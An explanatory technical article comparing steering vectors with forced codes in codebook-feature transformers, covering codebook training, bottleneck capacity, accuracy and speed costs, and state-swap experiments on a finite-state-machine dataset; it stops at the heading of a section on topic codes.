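# Steering language models by forcing discrete codes, compared with adding steering vectors

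## How does forcing a code differ from adding a vector?

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights learned in training. Most steering adds a vector. The operator takes a direction that corresponds to a concept, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the model's internal state. Forcing a code is a less common method that requires a model whose internal states are sums of entries, called codes, from a learned list, called a codebook. The operator makes a chosen code active in place of codes the model would have selected.

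Steering vectors are the older idea. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces them to 2019 work on recurrent networks, which transformers later displaced as language models. The term first meant a vector that makes a model produce one exact sentence, but it now usually means one that pushes the output towards a concept. Forced codes come from *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), which tested them on transformers with up to 410 million parameters, very small by current standards.

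### Inside a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The list is long: 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, the model that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, steered in 2023. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads, several of them side by side, bring in information from earlier tokens. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own) then transforms each token's vector without looking at the others. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each computes an output and adds it on,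 as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in their survey of the field:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The token's vector is h when it enters the layer and h″ when it leaves. This running sum, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added so far. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a three-token vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

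An activation is the vector that one part of the network, such as an attention head, an MLP block or the residual stream at some layer, produces for one token. Steering changes an activation partway through the computation. Every later layer reads the residual stream, so the change affects all of them, and attention carries it to later tokens.

### Why single neurons make poor handles

Steering a model toward a concept such as fire by increasing a single neuron rarely works. Individual neurons (the single coordinates of an activation, especially inside MLP blocks) tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so increasing one disturbs all of them. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

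In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in a small network. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

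The pentagon also shows how features interfere when they share dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one unit of a feature registers as about 0.31 units of each neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees) and as −0.81 units of each of the two features further round. A later step that sets negative values to zero can remove the −0.81, but not the 0.31. The network can tolerate this interference as long as the features rarely occur together. A space with many dimensions can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are well suited to sharing dimensions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

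Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so such neurons do not prove superposition. For steering, the cause matters less than the fact that single neurons respond to several concepts. In the residual stream, we don't even have a reason to expect a concept to line up with one coordinate, since no operation there treats the coordinates one at a time.

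One solution is to look for a direction that spans many coordinates. The other is to rebuild the network so that its activations consist of discrete pieces. The rebuilt network has far more of these pieces than neurons, but uses only a few at each token.

### The two interventions in two dimensions

Adding a vector takes one line, here in the form that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give it:

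h ← h + αv

The steering vector v sets the direction in which an activation moves, and the steering strength α sets how far it moves. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and v = (0, 1) is the direction for fire. With α = 1 the activation becomes (3, 2), and with α = 3 it becomes (3, 4). A negative α moves the activation away from fire, so α = −1 gives (3, 0). The first coordinate stays at 3 whatever the strength.

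In a codebook model there is an extra step before any steering. The model compares the activation a with every code c in the codebook by cosine similarity, a·c / (|a||c|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. It keeps the k most similar codes, adds them together, and passes on the sum instead of the activation. Take k = 2 and a codebook of just three codes: c₁ = (2, 0), c₂ = (1, 1) and c₃ = (0, 2), where c₃ is the code for fire. The similarities of (3, 1) to these codes are about 0.95, 0.89 and 0.32, so c₁ and c₂ become active and the model passes on (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). (The sum matches the original only because the example is so tidy. In a real model it differs from the activation it replaces.)

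The operator can force the fire code, c₃, in two ways. One is to replace c₂, the active code least similar to the activation, with c₃, which gives c₁ + c₃ = (2, 2). The other is to replace every active code with a copy of c₃, which gives (0, 4). When k = 1, both options give the same result.

Replacing a single code amounts to adding c₃ − c₂ to the output. The subtracted code changes from token to token, depending on which code was the weakest, whereas αv is the same everywhere. Replacing all the codes makes the output k·c₃ for every token, which discards everything this part of the network had computed. The residual stream still keeps what the other parts have written to it, because Tamkin and colleagues place their codebooks on the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks, before those outputs join the stream.

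Tamkin and colleagues contrast features as directions with features as points. Distance along a direction carries information, but its meaning is not always clear. A larger value might mean that the feature is stronger in the text, or only that the network is more confident of its presence, and it is hard to tell whether a value of 0.52 counts as present at all. A code is a vector of fixed length that is either active or not, so it conveys one bit. Properties that come in degrees, such as sentiment, may therefore be harder to represent with codes. A codebook model may be able to express them by activating several codes together or by learning separate codes for different degrees, but someone who forces a single code can apply it only at one fixed strength.

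### What the operator chooses

| Choice | Adding a vector | Forcing a code |
|---|---|---|
| What to insert | A direction v, often the difference between activations on contrasting examples | The index of a code, found by reading the texts on which it is active |
| Where in the network | A layer, or several | One or more codebooks |
| At which tokens | All positions, or only some | All positions, or only some |
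| How much | The strength α, which can be any number | How many of the k active codes to replace |

These choices can greatly affect the result. Subramani reports an experiment in making a small GPT-2 model reproduce a given sentence exactly. Vectors added at the sixth or seventh layer scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. Vectors added to the token embeddings, before the first layer, scored 34, and those added at the very end of the network scored 7. Researchers also differ in which positions they steer. In Subramani's experiment, a vector at the first position alone worked nearly as well as one at every position, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add theirs at every token of the prompt and the reply.

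Adding a vector usually requires a search for the right layer and strength. Turner and colleagues tried combinations of the two and found that strengths between 3 and 15 were typical, though these figures mean little without the length of v, because doubling that length has the same effect as doubling α. Tamkin and colleagues cite it as an advantage of codes that the user does not have to try many magnitudes at each layer. This reduces the work of tuning, but the user has to find the right codes. Tamkin and colleagues' largest model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and in the version they steered, every head has its own codebook of 10,000 codes. The user therefore has to find the codes for fire among 3.84 million entries in 384 codebooks.

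### An existing model or a new one

The largest practical difference is which models each method works on. An operator can add a vector to any model whose activations can be read and changed, but can force a code only in a model that has been trained to run on codes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the appeal of activation steering to leaving the model's parameters frozen, an advantage that forcing codes lacks because it requires this training.

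Codebooks work poorly when they are added to a model whose weights stay fixed. When Tamkin and colleagues froze their 24-layer model and trained only the codebooks, it predicted the next token correctly 31 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when they finetuned the whole network along with the codebooks. So the weights have to change, and the operator then studies and steers what they call "a new network rather than the original one". The new network is usually slightly worse on all text, including text that nobody wants to steer. Someone who already has a model in service cannot force a code in it without first replacing it. An operator can, however, add vectors to a codebook model.

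### Three grounds for comparison

Precision is how reliably an intervention changes the intended property. If the target is fire, precision is how often the steered text is about fire. Classification precision, a separate quantity, is the share of a code's activations that occur on the right kind of text. A code can detect fire very accurately and still have little effect on the output when someone forces it.

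A side effect is any unintended change caused by an intervention, such as clumsier prose, wrong answers or a shift in another concept. Ong and colleagues distinguish a steering vector's self-effect, on its target, from its cross-effects on everything else. They steered three open-weight models towards one behaviour at a time and had another language model score the replies on 67 behaviours, including concision and refusal. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a statistically significant cross-effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. Random directions of the same kind barely changed the scores, so the cross-effects were not just the result of disturbing the network.

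Control of strength means how finely and predictably an operator can set the size of the effect. An operator can vary a vector's strength continuously, but the output may change abruptly. In one of Subramani's examples, a vector for positive sentiment leaves "the desserts were very bland" unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the desserts become "very tasty". When steered toward negative sentiment, "the taste is excellent!" is also unchanged at the first two strengths, then becomes "the taste is bitter and bitter". Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that an intermediate strength works best, and that this strength varies with the prompt.

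The three grounds are not independent. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, and found that the intended effect and the side effects of steering generally grow together as strength increases. A method can therefore appear to have few side effects only because it was run at low strength. A fair test compares side effects at settings where both methods hit the target equally often. With a vector, the operator can adjust α until the hit rates match. With a forced code, the operator can only change how many active codes to replace and in how many codebooks, which allows a limited number of settings, and none of them may give a matching hit rate.

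## How is a language model trained to run on codes?

To make a codebook model, Tamkin and colleagues add codebooks to a pretrained language model and then finetune the whole network, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. They finetuned Pythia 410M, an open model with 24 layers, for 20,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. They also finetuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters for 100,000 steps on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by a language model. Going by the batch sizes and sequence lengths, finetuning took about 0.5 billion tokens for the larger model and 4.9 billion for the smaller.

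The version Tamkin and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 used the same method as the 2023 preprint, and its largest model was the same size. Its abstract added one result, that forced codes could also change the gender of pronouns.

### Where the codebooks go

As in the two-dimensional example, the model replaces each activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. The sum is unweighted, so even the least similar of the k codes is added at full length. Before the comparison, the model rescales the activation with layer normalization, which Tamkin and colleagues found made training more accurate and more stable.

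The codebook's position differs between attention heads and MLP blocks. In Pythia 410M, the residual stream has 1,024 numbers and each layer has 16 attention heads, so each head produces 64 numbers. A matrix converts those 64 numbers into an update to the residual stream, and the codebook sits just before that matrix. An attention code is therefore a vector of 64 numbers, and activating it always contributes the same 1,024-number vector to the stream. An MLP block has one codebook, placed after the block. Its codes have 1,024 numbers and go into the stream unchanged.

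Tamkin and colleagues keep codebooks off the residual stream because deep networks depend on it to train well. As a result, a codebook model does not run on codes alone. In the version they steered, only the attention heads have codebooks. The MLP blocks still write continuous vectors to the stream, and each token's starting vector stays there too. But only attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, so everything that reaches a token from earlier ones passes through codes.

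### What finetuning minimizes

The training loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ · L_MSE

L_LM = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

L_MSE = MSE(Q(a), stop-gradient(a))

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, the same one Pythia was originally trained with. It is low when the model gives a high probability to each token xᵢ that comes next. L_MSE is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the activation a that enters a codebook and the sum of codes Q(a) that leaves it. λ sets the weight of L_MSE, and Tamkin and colleagues set it to 1.

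Training includes a reconstruction loss because cosine similarity ignores length. The codes (1, 1) and (10, 10) are equally similar to an activation of (3, 1), but they add very different amounts to the output. Without this loss, codes can keep growing during training and make it unstable.

If the codebook from the earlier example, with codes (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) and k = 2, receives an activation a of (3, 2), the first two codes become active and their sum is (3, 1). The errors are 0 and 1, so the mean squared error is 0.5. Training could reduce this error by moving the two codes until their sum is closer to (3, 2). It could also change the rest of the network to bring the activation closer to (3, 1), but the activation would then serve its original function less well. The stop-gradient prevents this second kind of change by treating a as a constant. Tamkin and colleagues found the stop-gradient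 important for avoiding damage to the network's capabilities. The activation can still change during finetuning, but only in response to the language-modelling loss.

Choosing the top k codes is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so training uses a straight-through estimator. This passes gradients back as though the step were not there and updates only the chosen codes.

### How much information gets through

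A codebook limits how much one part of the network can pass to the rest. Since the codes are either active or not, and their order does not matter, the output depends only on which set of k codes is active. The number of bits needed to identify that set is the channel capacity:

capacity = ⌈log₂ (C choose k)⌉

C is the number of codes, "C choose k" is the number of possible sets of k codes, and the brackets mean rounding up. The toy codebook above has three possible pairs, so its capacity is 2 bits. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, there are 10,000 possibilities, or 14 bits. With k = 8 there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possibilities, or 91 bits, and with k = 100 the capacity is 804 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,384 bits, and still takes 4,096 at 4 bits each.

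In a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, Tamkin and colleagues say the bottleneck shrinks the information in an activation by a factor of more than 100. That fits a comparison of 91 bits with 16,384, but this comparison overstates the reduction for the attention codebooks in the larger model. The 91 bits are for one head, while the 1,024-number vector is as wide as all 16 heads together. One head's 64 numbers take 1,024 bits, so the reduction is about 11-fold, and a whole layer of heads can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits. With k = 64, the same calculation gives 555 bits per head and 8,880 per layer, which is more than the vector carries at 4 bits per number. An MLP codebook with k = 100 can be compared directly with the vector, and the reduction is about 20-fold. These bottlenecks are still tight, but less so than the factor of 100 suggests.

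These capacities are all upper limits, and a trained codebook probably uses much less. In one of the TinyStories models, a few codes are active extremely often and most are hardly ever active. In a small model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on sequences from a finite state machine, each codebook used at most 3,071 of its 10,000 codes after training, and one used only 11. But starting with fewer codes gave worse accuracy, so the codes that end up unused seem to help optimization.

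### The cost in accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues measure the cost mainly by how well the finished model predicts the next token.

| Dataset | Model | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 410M, finetuned without codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| WikiText-103 | 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68 |
| WikiText-103 | 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| WikiText-103 | 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47 |
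| WikiText-103 | 410M, grouped MLP codebooks, 16 × (k = 64) | 2.57 | 48.46 |
| WikiText-103 | 160M, finetuned without codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75 |
| TinyStories | 21M, pretrained only | 1.82 | 56.22 |
| TinyStories | 21M, finetuned without codebooks | 1.57 | 59.27 |
| TinyStories | 21M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91 |
| TinyStories | 21M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47 |

The model later steered with Wikipedia topics has attention codebooks and k = 8. It predicts the correct token 3.84 percentage points less often than the same model without codebooks. The geometric mean of the probability it gives the correct token is also lower, at about 6.5 percent instead of 9.0 percent. At this setting, adding codebooks raises the loss about as much as switching to an ordinary finetuned model with 160 million parameters, the next size down in the Pythia series.

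Raising k from 8 to 64 recovers 1.76 of the 3.84 lost points, but it also loosens the bottleneck. An operator who replaces one active code then changes one of 64 instead of one of eight.

MLP codebooks did worse in the large model. Even with 100 active codes, accuracy fell by 8 points, and raising k further brought diminishing returns. Splitting each MLP output into 16 chunks of 64 numbers, with a separate codebook for each chunk, raised accuracy to 48.46 percent. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the chunks, because the grouped version also has up to 1,024 active codes per block instead of 100. Its codebooks also trained with a learning rate ten times higher, which by itself raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percent and which no other model used. Some of the accuracy losses in the table may therefore come from poor tuning rather than the bottleneck itself.

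On TinyStories, attention codebooks lower accuracy by 1.36 points compared with a finetuned model without codebooks, and MLP codebooks don't lower it. The model with attention codebooks is more accurate than the pretrained model, at 57.91 percent versus 56.22, but the pretrained model did not get the extra finetuning on the stories. The larger drop in accuracy on WikiText-103 could come from the harder text or from passing through 24 layers of codebooks instead of one, and the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

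Tamkin and colleagues write in their FAR.AI summary that accuracy usually falls by less than 5 percent. The steered WikiText model's accuracy fell by 3.84 percentage points, which is 7.6 percent of the original accuracy, so it fits that description only if "5 percent" means percentage points. The drop is also an average over all tokens, and the experiments don't test whether it is spread evenly or concentrated in some ability that an operator would miss. The only evidence on this is a few sample passages, which are mostly grammatical but unreliable on facts with or without codebooks.

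### The cost in speed and size

Comparing each activation with 10,000 codes slows the model. On one A100 GPU, Tamkin and colleagues measured 14.8 tokens per second for the ordinary 410M model and 4.6 for the codebook version, a slowdown of 69 percent. FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, raised the speed to 7.2 tokens per second, still 51 percent slower than the ordinary model. The slowdown was smaller for a 70M model, which went from 57.5 tokens per second to 27.9 without FAISS and 37.4 (35 percent slower) with it. They expect approximate search and purpose-built GPU code to narrow the gap.

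The codes also need memory. The attention codebooks hold about 246 million numbers (384 codebooks × 10,000 codes × 64 numbers per code), in addition to the model's original 410 million parameters. The model therefore needs about 60% more storage and runs at half speed or less, but is only as accurate as a 160M model.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) criticizes codebooks for slowing generation and for changing the standard architecture, which makes the model harder to use with existing software. Its alternative restricts which neurons and attention units can be active, but only during training, so the finished model is a standard transformer that runs at normal speed. This may suit someone who wants a more interpretable model. It doesn't help someone who wants to force codes, because the finished model lacks the codebooks that slow generation but make forcing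 possible.

### Why the original weights cannot stay fixed

The frozen 24-layer model that reached only 31 percent accuracy was one of several variants that Tamkin and colleagues trained to see which parts of their method matter. These are the next-token accuracies:

| Version with attention codebooks | TinyStories (%) | WikiText-103 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights, everything finetuned | 57.91 | 46.16 |
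| Random starting weights, everything trained | 55.67 | 38.53 |
| Original weights frozen, codebooks trained to predict text | 47.08 | 31.22 |
| Original weights frozen, codebooks trained only to reconstruct activations | 51.73 | 28.35 |

(The full method scores 46.16 percent on WikiText-103 here and 46.68 in the main results, a small discrepancy next to the other gaps.)

On TinyStories too, freezing the weights lowers performance by about 11 points, far more than the codebooks do when the rest of the network can adapt. The layers of a frozen network were trained on its usual activations but now receive rough approximations of them. When the weights can change, earlier layers can learn to produce activations that the codes represent well, and later layers can learn to use the approximations. Starting from random weights also lowers performance, though only by about 2 points on TinyStories,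 where finetuning used ten times as many tokens.

In the table's TinyStories results, frozen weights did worse with codebooks trained to predict text than with codebooks that only learned to reconstruct activations. This is odd because training directly for prediction should improve prediction, so the optimization may have gone badly in that run. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings thoroughly for each variant. The gap between frozen and finetuned weights is large enough that better tuning would probably narrow it but not close it, though the exact sizes of the differences are not very reliable.

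Finetuning also helps a model run on another kind of bottleneck, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a frozen model's activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers usually train one to study a model from outside, but its output can also replace the activation, much as a sum of codes does. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted SAEs at seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The loss rose to 7.83, a typical probability of about 0.04 percent for the correct token. They then kept the SAEs fixed and finetuned the model around them through small additions to its weight matrices, which reduced the loss to 2.78, or about 6 percent. With SAEs at only three layers, finetuning reduced it from 3.55 to 2.45. SAE features have adjustable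 weights, so they can carry more information than on-or-off codes, but the frozen model still predicted text very poorly with several SAEs in place.

Chen and colleagues finetune their model to match the next-token probabilities it gave before they inserted the SAEs, whereas Tamkin and colleagues train theirs to predict the text. Matching the old probabilities might keep a codebook model closer to the original model, but Tamkin and colleagues did not try it.

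### The cost above a billion parameters

The largest codebook model is small, so its resource use is a poor guide to what a model of useful size would need. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) argue that Tamkin and colleagues did not address the inefficiency of wide codebooks. This is a little harsh given the experiments with FAISS, although those only speed up the search and don't reduce the storage the codes need.

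The ParityTransformer, designed by Mack and colleagues, has a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP block. It computes each vector from its index number when needed, instead of storing a list of learned vectors, and it searches a hierarchy of candidates instead of scoring every one. The selected vectors have weights, so they are not strictly on-or-off codes. As with codebooks, many entries tended to go unused. In early experiments, up to 90 percent of them fell out of use during training, until the team began standardizing each entry's score against its running average.

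Mack and colleagues trained sparse models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens. Ordinary transformers of the same sizes reached roughly the same loss after 2.13 billion and 3.0 billion tokens, so the sparse models needed about nine and seven times as much text, respectively. Including the extra time per token, they estimate that training at 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time as training an ordinary model of similar ability. At matched loss, the sparse models did about as well on standard benchmarks, so a bottleneck need not limit a model's ability. A codebook model that starts from pretrained weights avoids much of the extra training, but these experiments don't show how well it would keep its accuracy at that size.

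### A different network to steer

After finetuning, the network's attention heads or MLP blocks compute with codes, but not every code is readable. In the one-layer models, most codes had a recognisable meaning. In the larger model, many codes look uninterpretable at a glance, according to a post from the Stanford AI Lab. More effort might reveal what they do, or they might have no simple description. Either way, the operator can steer only by forcing codes whose effects someone has worked out.

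If the finetuned model has a code for football, the original model may represent football in a similar way, or finetuning may have created the representation. Earlier tests of the original model's accuracy or behaviour may also not apply to the version with codebooks, so someone would have to repeat them on that version.

This complicates a comparison with steering vectors. Forcing a code in the WikiText model and adding a vector to Pythia 410M would differ in the intervention, the codebooks and the finetuning on Wikipedia. Adding the vector to the finetuned model without codebooks would remove the finetuning difference. Adding it to the codebook model would remove the codebook difference too, and would show which intervention works better in the same network. However, that comparison would not measure the effect of the codebooks themselves, which reduce accuracy by 3.84 points even when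 no code is forced.

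## Can a forced code put a model in a different state?

The cleanest test of forced codes uses an artificial language with known rules. Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and can make only certain moves between them. Because they built the machine, they knew its state at every step and which states could follow, so they could check whether a code stood for a state and whether forcing the code for another state changed the model's predictions to match that state.

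### A language with 100 states

The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has 10 randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to each with probability 0.1. The TokFSM dataset consists of random walks through these states.

The model reads single digits, with nothing to mark where one state ends and the next begins. It receives the walk 18, 00, 39 as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. At the second digit of a state, the model has to identify the state and predict the first digit of a successor. One token later, it has to combine the state with that first digit to predict the successor's second digit.

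This gives the model more combinations to track than it has neurons. A state's 10 successors begin with about seven different digits on average, which makes 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it. The transformer has four layers with four attention heads each, and its activations are only 128 numbers long.

### Codes for states

Tamkin and colleagues analysed a version with codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks. Each codebook has 10,000 codes, with one active at a time (k = 1). They found state codes in the MLP codebooks of layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0). Each state code is active on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in layer 2 is active on the 0 of state 40 in the sequence 50-40-59. The same layers have state-plus-digit codes, which are active one token later, on a particular digit after a particular state, such as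 the 5 after state 40.

Layer 0 has no state codes, probably because its MLP block receives only the current digit. Attention and the MLP block run in parallel in each layer, so the first MLP block can't use information from earlier digits. It uses just 11 codes, which would fit one for each digit and one for a marker at the start of the sequence. From layer 1 onwards, the MLP blocks can also use what attention has brought in from earlier digits.

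The state codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, meaning that about 3 in 100 detections were wrong. Tamkin and colleagues compared each code with the single neuron that best detected the same state. Because a neuron's value is continuous, they set a threshold at which the neuron detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. The best neurons averaged 70.5 percent precision. A direction across many neurons may pick out a state much better than any one of them, so this comparison is not evidence against steering vectors.

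Some codes do not correspond to a single state. Code 2527 in layer 1 is active on the 9 in both 04-89 and 48-90. The last three digits read are 4, 8, 9 in both cases, but the machine has just reached state 89 in the first and has just left state 48 in the second. Some attention codes are active on all states that begin with a certain digit, and Tamkin and colleagues could find no pattern in other codes.

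### Swapping one state for another

High precision does not prove that the model uses a code, so Tamkin and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the active code with one for a different state and letting the model continue.

Suppose the model has read 50-40. The successors of state 40 include 46, 59, 74 and 87, so a 4, 5, 7 or 8 is likely to come next. The operator wants the model to behave as if it were in state 44, whose successors include 01 and 27. The operator therefore replaces the code for 40 with the code for 44 at the final 0, in the MLP codebooks of layers 1, 2 and 3. The text still reads 50-40, but if the codes carry the state, the model should now give much more probability to 0 and 2.

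Tamkin and colleagues measured the result with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q. It compares each of them with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x))

The sum runs over every possible next token x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as M becomes a worse description of P. The JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical. The published code on Hugging Face uses natural logarithms, so the JSD has a maximum of about 0.69, which it reaches when no token is possible under both P and Q.

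Tamkin and colleagues normalize the reported figures by setting the distance between the original prediction and the target prediction to 1, so a swap with no effect scores 1 and a perfect swap scores 0. Suppose the model was certain of a 9 and the swap is meant to make it certain of a 7. A swap that leaves 90 percent on the 7 and 10 percent on the 9 scores about 0.05. A swap that only makes the model give all ten digits equal probability still lowers the score to about 0.76. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model has moved towards the target state, but a score near 0 is strong evidence.

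Across 500 random state transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers shifted the average prediction most of the way to the target distribution. Swapping the state-plus-digit codes made the two distributions almost identical. This second test is demanding because the machine's 1,000 transitions are spread over 686 combinations of state and first digit. Each combination allows only about 1.5 second digits on average, so the swap usually has to move the model from one specific digit to another.

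Swapping the code in only one MLP layer, or swapping only the attention codes, had much less effect. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the model stores the state mainly across several MLP layers. After a swap in layer 1 alone, the digits 4 and 0 are still available in the residual stream, and layers 2 and 3 can activate their own codes for state 40. A swap in layer 3 alone doesn't remove what layers 1 and 2 have already added.

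The attention codes may have little effect for a different reason. Attention has to supply only the earlier digit. If the target is state 73, its attention codes can signal to later layers that the previous digit was a 7, but the current token is still a 0, so the combination indicates state 70.

MLP blocks also do much of the state updating in models without codebooks. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, a 2025 mechanistic study, examined transformers that track a sequence of permutations and write out each intermediate result. It found that MLP blocks are mainly responsible for the state transitions, and that late-layer MLP blocks promote the correct next token.

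### Why states share codes in later layers

In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Tamkin and colleagues write that almost every state gets a separate MLP code. They call a code pure if only one state activates it or, for codes that represent a state and a digit together, only one combination of the two. Purity starts very high and declines in later layers as different states come to share codes. The number of MLP codes in use also falls, from 1,027 in layer 1 to 943 in layer 2 and 247 in layer 3, so layer 3 has too few for each of the 686 state-and-digit combinations to have its own.

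The combinations that share a code tend to have similar continuations. Tamkin and colleagues found that the JSD between their next-token distributions was much smaller than for random pairs. States 40 and 05, for example, can both lead to 59. If neither has another successor in the fifties, a 5 after either state means a 9 must come next. The model has to use the state to work this out, but afterwards it only has to store the 9. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that codes merge because the model is moving from identifying the state to forming its prediction.

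A code in the last layer may therefore represent a prediction more than a state. That makes the swap somewhat less impressive, since forcing a code that means "9 comes next" is close to editing the output directly. But swapping only the last layer's codes wasn't enough, so the earlier codes, which distinguish the states better, must matter too.

### The model often breaks the machine's rules

The model in these experiments had not learned the machine very well. Tamkin and colleagues had each of their models generate sequences and counted how often it moved to one of the 10 states allowed next. A model that chose states at random would do so 10 percent of the time.

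| Codebooks | k | Codes per codebook | Next-token accuracy (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Attention and MLP (used for the swaps) | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

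Next-token accuracy hardly varies, because the successors are random and even a perfect model could not score much above 46 percent. The damage is clearer in the transitions that the swapped model generates, more than a third of which are impossible in the real machine.

The model probably does better than this on real sequences. With 10 equally likely successors, a perfect model has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, per transition. The swapped model's loss is 1.269 per token, or 2.54 per transition. To get a loss that low, it must give valid successors at least 79 percent of the probability on average. It seems to do worse when it continues sequences that contain its own mistakes.

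The more accurate models are harder to use for this experiment. The attention-only model makes almost as many valid transitions as the original, but it has no MLP codes to swap. The model with k = 128 does about as well, but each of its codebooks has 128 active codes at every token, so the state could be spread over many of them. Tamkin and colleagues report swaps only for the k = 1 model, so we don't know whether swapping codes would work as well in a model that follows the rules reliably.

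The JSD function in the published code compares two sets of model outputs, so the target appears to be the model's own predictions in the other state, including its errors. A score of 0 would mean that the steered model makes the same predictions as it normally does in state 44, which may differ from what the machine does there.

Each swap was also scored on only the next token. The digits 4 and 0 remain in the text, so the first attention layer can read them again at the following token. To make the model finish the move out of state 44, an operator would probably have to force a state-plus-digit code at that token too.

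### What a steering vector might have done

Tamkin and colleagues did not try steering vectors on TokFSM. But swapping one code for another amounts to adding their difference, here c₄₄ − c₄₀, as in the two-dimensional example. The experiment therefore shows that adding suitable vectors, one per layer, can change the model's apparent state, but not whether someone could find equally good vectors without a codebook.

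An obvious candidate for the steering vector is the average activation in state 44 minus the average in state 40, taken from the ordinary model, which makes valid transitions 96.77 percent of the time. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a similar edit for another task with hidden states. The edit adds a difference of averages, restricted to 16 directions, to the residual stream at the token for the current state. The token itself stays the same, and the paper tests whether the model works out its next state from the edited value.

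Continuous edits have switched a model's state almost completely without discrete codes, though on a different task from TokFSM. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that predict sequences produced by interacting agents. It overwrites the part of the residual stream that represents a belief about an agent's state with the belief from a different sequence. The edited model then predicts the next token of that other sequence almost as well as the unedited model predicts the next token of its own. The paper also mixes the two beliefs in varying proportions, which a codebook with k = 1 cannot do. Because the task is different and the edit overwrites part of an activation rather than adding a fixed vector, these results don't show which method would work better on TokFSM.

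Anyone could run the direct comparison. The machine is available in taufeeque's *TokFSM* dataset, and the repository *TokFSM_k1_codebook_model* (taufeeque, 2023) holds the codebook model.

Even if codes clearly won there, they might still be hard to use on ordinary text. With 100 known states, an operator can run the model on examples of each one and note which codes become active, but English has no such list of states.

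## Can forced topic codes change what a model writes about?

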